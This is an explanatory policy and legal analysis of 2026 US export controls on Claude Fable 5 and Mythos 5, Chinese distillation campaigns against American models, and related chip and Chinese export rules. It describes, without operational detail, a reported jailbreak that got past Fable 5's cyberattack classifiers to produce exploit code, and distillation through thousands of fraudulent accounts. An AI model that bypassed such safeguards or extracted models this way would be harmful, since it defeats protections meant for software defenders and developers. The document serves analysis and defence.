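Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so customers can use them only through hosted access. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular leading AI model on national security grounds. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

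### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They are versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

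American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A week earlier, an executive order had set up a voluntary system for such reviews. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the order as disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.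 The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The order was an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had sent Nvidia such letters about chips as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

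Lutnick avoided having to define a dangerous model by naming two products. Anthropic knew exactly which models the order covered, but other developers could not tell what would lead to a similar letter. An official told Axios that no other model was a threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos, but that standard is hard to apply without a published test.

Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

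### The reported jailbreak

The government was concerned that foreigners could gain Mythos-level hacking abilities through Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said officials would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

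Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

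Anthropic later tried the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could reproduce it. This is good evidence that the researchers had not uncovered an ability unique to Fable 5, but it does not show whether someone could have taken the approach further. Anthropic was also judging its own product, though it reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

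Part of the disagreement was about how much any single jailbreak matters. Anthropic distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, from a narrow one. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the company expected that somebody eventually would, for its models or anyone else's. It had set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic thought the Amazon result fell within this margin.

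### Exemption and withdrawal

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and talks continued for two weeks. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

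Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It had a short list of known users who defended important computer systems, while Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

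In his third letter, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

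Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and set aside computing power for government research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale could have given officials and the company common criteria for their discussions on 12 June.

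### Whether a model is "technology"

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the 2018 Act's authority to impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. That section lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

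Both powers apply only to items, so the government would first have to show that a model is an item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the wording dates back at least to 1996, long before today's AI models. Technology must also be information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. An obvious candidate would be hacking software, some of which is on the Commerce Control List, but a general-purpose model fits awkwardly into a test of whether technology is "peculiarly responsible" for a listed capability.

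Lutnick's letter was also unclear about which part of a model it covered. It referred only to "the model", which might mean the weights, the surrounding software or the service as a whole. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had controlled weights but not the code that runs them.

The government could argue instead that a model is software, since nobody can run the weights without a program. That argument would probably be enough to control an ordinary export, but not to control access by foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled programs. To stop a French engineer in San Francisco from using Fable 5, Commerce had to show either that the model was technology or that the engineer could see its source code.

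### Remote use and the BIS opinions

Even if a model is technology, using it from abroad is not obviously an export. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The cloud industry came to rely on these opinions and another from 2011. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

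According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners remotely use software hosted on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, Anthropic exports nothing when a developer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract and gets back a few paragraphs, unless the answer contains controlled technology.

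The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested building the government's case on that exception. A model's answer might count as technology if someone needed the information in it to develop a controlled item, and Anthropic plainly releases each answer to the user. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter mentioned no such answers and imposed its licence requirement on the models themselves. When the order took effect, the answers it was meant to prevent did not yet exist, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The theory could support a rule against giving foreigners particular kinds of answer, but it is much harder to see how it could support a ban that also covers uses such as asking Fable 5 to check a contract.

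Lutnick's wording did not help. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by a policy institute, quotes the letter as covering any "sending or taking of the model out of the United States". Read literally, this describes a transfer of the weights. If Anthropic had accepted that reading, it could have kept the weights where they were and left its service running. It took the order to cover remote use, as officials evidently intended, and it had little reason to test a narrower reading with criminal penalties at stake. (China's 2026 draft controls treat hosted access differently.)

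The order had a stronger legal basis where it applied to some of Anthropic's own staff. An engineer with access to the weights or source code receives far more than a model's answers, and giving a foreign engineer that access looks much like an ordinary deemed export. The order's least disputed use of export law was therefore to lock out employees, though the company presumably needed some of them to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick exempted the employees two weeks later.

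BIS has since taken a more cautious approach to remote use. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if a party to the deal knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The requirement applies when the chips are shipped, so BIS can limit remote use without treating a login as an export. BIS described the rule as a measure on remote access to chips and servers. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

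### Named countries and a worldwide requirement

Section 744.22 is about military-intelligence users in particular countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The government does have an argument that a requirement limited to Russia and China may achieve little. A Russian intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account under his own name from Moscow. He might use a stolen Canadian identity or a front company in Dubai, and a service open to the public cannot easily tell him from a genuine customer. Anthropic was also already keeping out users in adversary countries, so an order limited to those countries would have added almost nothing.

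But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful online service, which would make the list of countries in section 744.22 meaningless. The reasoning also does not explain why Americans were exempt, since the officer could also use a stolen American identity.

The 2018 Act is not limited to particular countries, so it might fill the gap, but it has its own procedure. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip that process. They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities,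 which is a version of the Act's foreign availability factor. Commerce could reply that Congress allowed interim controls so that officials would not have to wait. The disagreement is over whether Commerce may impose an interim control before officials have identified the technology.

BIS could instead have used the 0Y521 series, as it did for satellite-image software in 2020, but it would have had to publish a technical description. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might use the series for AI models once it knows which features worry it. Other developers could then tell whether the control covered their models, although remote use would still not count as an export.

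Hosted access is the weakest step in the government's case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order, Rozenshtein considered the legal authority "plausible" and the facts murky. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) recalls that some commentators had expected the courts to reject almost immediately another measure against Anthropic, its designation as a supply chain risk. That designation was still in force in June. So a judge might well uphold an emergency order that a neutral reader of the regulations would reject.

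### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

A customer of Anthropic, rather than Anthropic itself, sued over the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, employs Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, which it said had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's arguments that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law.

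The order clearly covered the Canadian developers. It did not cover Legion's American staff, and the government could argue that they lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic decided to shut it down for everybody. That defence would be weak if Anthropic had no other way to comply.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion filed, which left the court with no licence requirement to cancel. Legion could argue that the dispute continues because the department expressly reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. No court appears to have ruled on either point, or on whether hosted access is an export.

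### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the question first. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may license and punish under the 2018 Act. Its sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, but the House text is broad enough to cover much more. The Senate has its own version, and IAPS compares the two.

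| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Services | Any network connection, apparently including finished software | Rented computing infrastructure |
| Users | Any foreign person | People and organisations linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |

The House version would give BIS a much firmer basis for an order like the one in June, if a model counts as an item. The Senate version would not support such an order, because general-purpose models are not on the control list, Fable 5 is a finished service and most of its foreign users have no link to the four countries. IAPS wants the Senate version to also cover managed services on which customers train models, since a Chinese company could otherwise rent one of those instead of bare machines. It treats power over finished software as a separate question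 and says Congress should grant that power only with clear limits.

Supporters of the order could say that the bill merely confirms a power BIS already has. A pending bill is weak evidence of what an existing law means, but this one matches what BIS itself had told companies for 17 years.

An earlier version of the bill, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026) reported at the end of July that the new version was still waiting for a Senate vote and that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill.

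### Knowing who the user is

An order on access can withdraw a model that people are already using, which a control on weights cannot do once the file has been published or stolen. Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived. The provider can also keep records, and Anthropic stored Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. It could add the new classifier for every user at once, and it could reopen Mythos 5 to 100 organisations without restoring access for anyone else.

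A provider can choose among users only if it knows who they are. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, so Anthropic could block most users in China more easily than it could identify Chinese citizens in Chicago. Checking passports would not have been enough under the ordinary deemed export rule, which does not apply to permanent residents, so the company would also have needed to check immigration papers.

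The problem is worse when customers reach the model through other companies' products. If an American bank builds Fable 5 into its report-writing program, Anthropic can see that a request came from the bank's account, but not that an Indian analyst typed it. The bank knows its employees, but it may not know which of its programs use Fable 5, particularly if a supplier built them or they switch to the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace all such connections, including those made by AI agents that send requests with no person present. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which adds another company between it and the user.

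The exemption of 26 June avoided most of this because Lutnick approved organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic could use its contracts to check which organisation held an account, rather than having to check each person's nationality. The approved organisation then had to keep outsiders from using its account, much as a company does with any sensitive system.

That works for a model with a hundred institutional customers. For a public model, the provider would have to check identity documents before giving anyone access, or accept that some foreigners will get through. Banks already check their customers' identities, so this is feasible, but it would take months to set up, and criminals get past banks' checks with borrowed or stolen identities. A company given 90 minutes, or even a weekend, to separate users by nationality would in practice have to shut the service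 down.

### The order as an emergency measure

The best argument for the order is that the disruption it caused was temporary, while the harm it was meant to prevent might have been lasting. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) describes the government's case as stopping the deemed export first and settling the technical merits later. On 12 June officials had a report from a large and technically competent company that strangers could get past the safeguards on a model built on the same base as Mythos 5. Several other companies had called too. If the worst reading of the report had been right, attackers could have spent the weekend finding flaws in hospitals' and power companies' software. Officials had asked Anthropic to pause and it had refused. The pressure also worked, since Anthropic built a better classifier and promised closer cooperation within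 three weeks.

The critics' best evidence is the test on other models. If eight other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, switching off Fable 5 took a useful tool away from people who protect software without keeping that ability from anyone. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. CEPA objects that the government reviewed the model before launch, then used a mechanism meant for foreign adversaries to disable it within a day of a company's complaint.

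Others were more worried about the precedent. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American laboratories whenever someone reports a flaw. A person familiar with the episode described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Some evidence for that soon came from OpenAI, which released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the day of the partial exemption, but only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) thinks the security concern may have been legitimate or the response disproportionate, but sees no deliberate attempt to cut off Europe or other allies.

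The emergency argument is reasonable for the first few days, when officials knew less. It gets weaker with each day after Anthropic and the government had examined the report together, and Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. It also supports suspending a model, which is different from requiring a licence for foreigners. A jailbreak works equally well for criminals in the United States and abroad. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied in full while leaving the flaw open to more than 300 million Americans. The order dealt with the risk only because Anthropic could not check nationality and so took the model offline for everyone.

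Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, quoted by the Cato Institute, call export rules "ill-suited to govern AI systems that generate unlimited, dynamic outputs on demand". Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. A law written for AI systems could let officials suspend a hosted model for all users for a week or two, but require them to show the developer their evidence and to go to court for a longer suspension. It would have allowed the shutdown on 12 June and would probably have brought Fable 5 back sooner.

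## The 2026 dispute over distillation of American models

On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic complained to two US senators that people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had collected answers from Claude through almost 25,000 accounts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic believed they wanted the answers for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation can give a rival some of a model's ability while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on exporting weights does not prevent it.

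### How answers transfer ability

Suppose a developer wants its model to teach chess. It sends 100,000 positions to a stronger model, the teacher, and asks for the best move in each with an explanation. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the explanations word by word. With enough examples, the student can explain positions it has never seen, because it has learned patterns that the explanations share, such as checking whether a piece is defended.

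A teacher model's explanations are more useful than its bare answers because they correct the student model at every step. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, which saves paying people to do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude for this grading.

DeepSeek measured the benefit of distillation in its 2025 paper on R1. Its researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition that DeepSeek had used to test R1-Zero. The same base model scored only 47 per cent when the researchers instead trained it by rewarding correct answers to problems, even though this took much more computation. A competitor would probably gain less from a closed American model, because American companies hide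 much of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek could use all of R1's.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says, without giving figures, that distillation gave "significant uplift" in the company's own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected.

Distillation saves a developer the cost of expert-written solutions and of many failed experiments. It does not provide the teacher model's weights, training methods or safeguards, and the developer still needs a capable student model and the chips to train and run it. The student mostly does not acquire knowledge that never appears in the teacher's answers, though the general reasoning ability it gains can extend to subjects those answers do not cover. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges used to train it contained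 little about those subjects.

A distilled model also does not improve when the original model does, so its developer must return to the newer version to keep up. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This dependence on continued access makes distillation easier to disrupt than the use of a downloaded model. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly argued in April 2026 that the abilities of distilled models might not last as companies got better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

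### What the companies and agencies reported

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies. Its September report gave counts for seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | 151 million, May to July |
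| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Not included | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not included | No count |

Alibaba's total is almost 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, but an exchange is not necessarily a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, so those exchanges also served paying users. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. But the counts leave out anything Anthropic failed to detect. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but it competes with them and outsiders cannot check most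 of its evidence.

OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes that disclosure but gives no figures from it for the number of accounts or exchanges. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

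In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

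The advisory also disputed the widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training one of DeepSeek's models, because that figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

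### China's defence and the size of the effect

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). They were right that it is standard, since American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic accepts this but objects to secret, large-scale copying without the developer's permission. Just Security acknowledges a further charge of hypocrisy, since American laboratories trained their models on material from the internet, often without its owners' consent.

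People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' progress depends on distillation "in significant part".

The number of exchanges does not show how much distillation improved Chinese models. To measure that, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the American answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison for Claude or GPT. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread,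 but not of how much worse Chinese models would be without it. The claim that distillation is one factor among several fits the evidence better than the American official's claim, because a company also needs good engineers and a strong model of its own to make use of the answers.

### Contracts, trade secrets and computer fraud

Distillation is not itself illegal in the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer commercial access in China. The campaigns therefore broke Anthropic's terms, but the usual remedy for a breach of contract is a lawsuit for damages. Anthropic would have to sue whoever opened the accounts, often under false names, or prove that a company in China was responsible, and then collect the money. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International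 Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress to make intentional distillation a crime if it violates a company's terms.

Trade-secret law worked against Linwei Ding because he copied confidential files. A model's answers are harder to call secret because the developer sells them to anyone who opens an account. Its hidden reasoning is easier to call secret because the developer withholds it, but Just Security calls the status of extracted outputs a novel legal question. The same uncertainty would affect sanctions for trade-secret theft, such as those the State Department imposed on Ding's company.

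According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may be more suitable because it covers unauthorised access, and the distillation campaigns used fraudulent credentials. Prosecutors would not have to show that the models' answers were secret, but they would have little chance of arresting suspects who stay in China.

### The Entity List and H.R. 8283

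The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, often even for items that can be sold to others without one. BIS can add a company if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens national security or foreign policy interests. A Just Security article recommends that BIS list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which would stop them buying American chips directly. If that failed, the government could cut off their access to American cloud services and then freeze their assets.

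BIS has already put one of the companies, Zhipu, on the Entity List, in January 2025, for helping to modernise China's armed forces. Eighteen months later, according to Anthropic, Zhipu was running a distillation campaign against Claude. The listing controlled exports to Zhipu, but people who open accounts under false names do not apply for export licences, and using a hosted model may not count as an export. Zhipu also had less to lose from being caught because it was already listed.

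The threat of a listing might deter a company with more business in the United States. Anthropic pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange and has American operations, according to Tom Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). But the government has been reluctant to use the list. Uren cites a Reuters report from June that officials had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China can retaliate by restricting rare-earth exports, which was also a concern during the 2025 halt on chip-design software.

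H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would make the process more formal. According to Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, the Secretary of State would assess which companies were extracting American models' abilities without permission, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. Hansen supports the bill because it would give safety work more time, but concedes that companies could open new accounts.

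The bill would pressure officials to reach a decision about each company. As Hansen describes it, however, the bill would add little to the government's powers, because BIS can already list these companies. BIS has held back because listing them would harm relations with China, and committee members would face the same problem when they voted.

### A chess lesson and a missile design

The government could also try to treat a model's answers as controlled technology. A customer in China might ask an American model for a chess lesson, and then for an unpublished design for a missile's guidance system.

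The missile design is the easy case because it is information required for a weapon on the munitions list. Sending it to China needs a licence, which officials would almost certainly refuse. The same rule applies whether an engineer or a model wrote the design, and whether the customer plans to build the missile or train a model on the design.

The chess lesson does not help anyone make a controlled product. The government might argue that a million such lessons are information necessary to develop another model, much as Dagher argues that BIS could control expert-written training data. But the Commerce Control List has no entry for general-purpose models, so the lessons would be EAR99 at most, and most buyers in China would not need a licence. Zhipu might need one, because an Entity List listing can extend to EAR99 items.

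That combination would let BIS control ordinary answers, but only those given to listed companies, and only if a court accepted that answers such as chess lessons were technology. The provider would also have to know who the customer was. A provider that knows it is dealing with Zhipu can close the account without an export rule, as Anthropic already does.

A control based on content would miss most distillation. The campaigns mainly sought coding, reasoning and the ability to use software tools, so the answers they collected were much more like a chess lesson than a missile design. No single answer is dangerous, and a schoolchild learning chess could receive the same lesson. A rule strict enough to stop a competitor from gathering a million such answers would cover nearly everything that American AI companies sell abroad.

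### What providers can do

Providers look for groups of accounts that behave alike, such as hundreds sending similar questions about one skill. They share warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, ask suspicious customers to prove their identity and ban accounts they connect to a campaign. Anthropic's models also show a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. As a result, honest customers also see less of how the model reached its answer.

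The September advisory made a more troubling suggestion, that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That could harm a hospital or an engineering firm more than losing the account would.

Distillers blocked by one company's defences can move to another company's models. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's model. Providers therefore need to improve their defences together. They also cannot monitor distillation from open-weight models.

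Uren doubts that the government can do much about a large trade in unauthorised access that also serves Chinese students, researchers and programmers. He thinks the June order on Fable 5 probably would have stopped distillation of that model, but only because it stopped everyone from using it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote use of chips

Training a student model requires chips, and Chinese companies have been renting American ones in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation even though distillation weakens the controls.

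The Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this kind of rental on 19 November 2026 by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is from one of these countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Officials consider each licence application on its merits.

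The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that linked data centres count as one. Cornelißen puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

An H100 might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 750 of them would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A run of 6 × 10^24 operations, like the one for the sparse trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, would take over seven months. But if each of the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment were 5,000 tokens long, the same chips could train the 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once in under an hour. The limit is a serious obstacle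 to training a new leading model, but not to distilling an existing one into a much smaller student.

The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them to supply Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. It also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.

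### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that American measures were slowing two Chinese developers. Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

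A person familiar with Moonshot also said that safeguards had slowed its work. The company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot trains its models on chips rented abroad. If it lost all access to those chips, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027.

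These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and neither company had publicly confirmed them. Large training projects often run late for ordinary technical reasons, and people inside a struggling project may prefer to blame the US government. The predictions about Moonshot also depend on a complete loss of foreign computing power, but the rule allows rental below the limit and lets data centres apply for licences.

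The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, and existing data centres still had almost three months to apply, so it can have contributed little to Z.AI missing its November target unless data centres had cut off Chinese customers in advance. The safeguards are a more plausible cause of the delay, though the source said they were only part of the cause.

Later delays will be much harder to attribute to either the chip rule or the safeguards, because each makes the other more effective. A laboratory that cannot rent enough chips can rely more on American models' answers, and one that cannot get those answers can use more chips to generate and check its own training data. If either restriction alone would delay a model by one month, but both together would delay it by six, whichever came second would appear to have caused five months of the delay, even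 though it would have caused only one on its own.

Comparing the two companies may eventually help measure the effect of each restriction. Z.AI has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips, so the chip rule should hurt it less than Moonshot. If Moonshot fell much further behind while Z.AI recovered, that would suggest the rule was having an effect. If Moonshot instead sped up after turning to Google's and Meta's models, the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic would look like the main obstacle. But the companies also differ in staff, money and engineering. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others about three or four times its size. If other developers can make similar improvements, they may need fewer chips for the same ability, and the effect of either restriction will be even harder to measure.

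## China's 2026 draft controls on models, agents and training data

While American officials tried to stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models, the Chinese government was preparing export controls on Chinese AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

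The commerce and science ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001, and it has always covered more than weapons. In July 2025 they removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added methods for making battery cathodes, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes. Two earlier disputes, over TikTok and the start-up Manus, showed how such controls could affect the sale of an AI company.

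### TikTok and Manus

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese ministries restricted exports of technology for recommending personalised content based on data analysis. This category included the algorithm that picks each TikTok user's next video. ByteDance could still sell the brand and the user accounts, but it now needed a Chinese licence to include the algorithm, which was much of what a buyer would be paying for.

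The new entry had no numerical threshold, and its literal wording covered the recommendation software of many Chinese shopping and news apps. This vagueness mattered little to Beijing because it was concerned with one particular sale.

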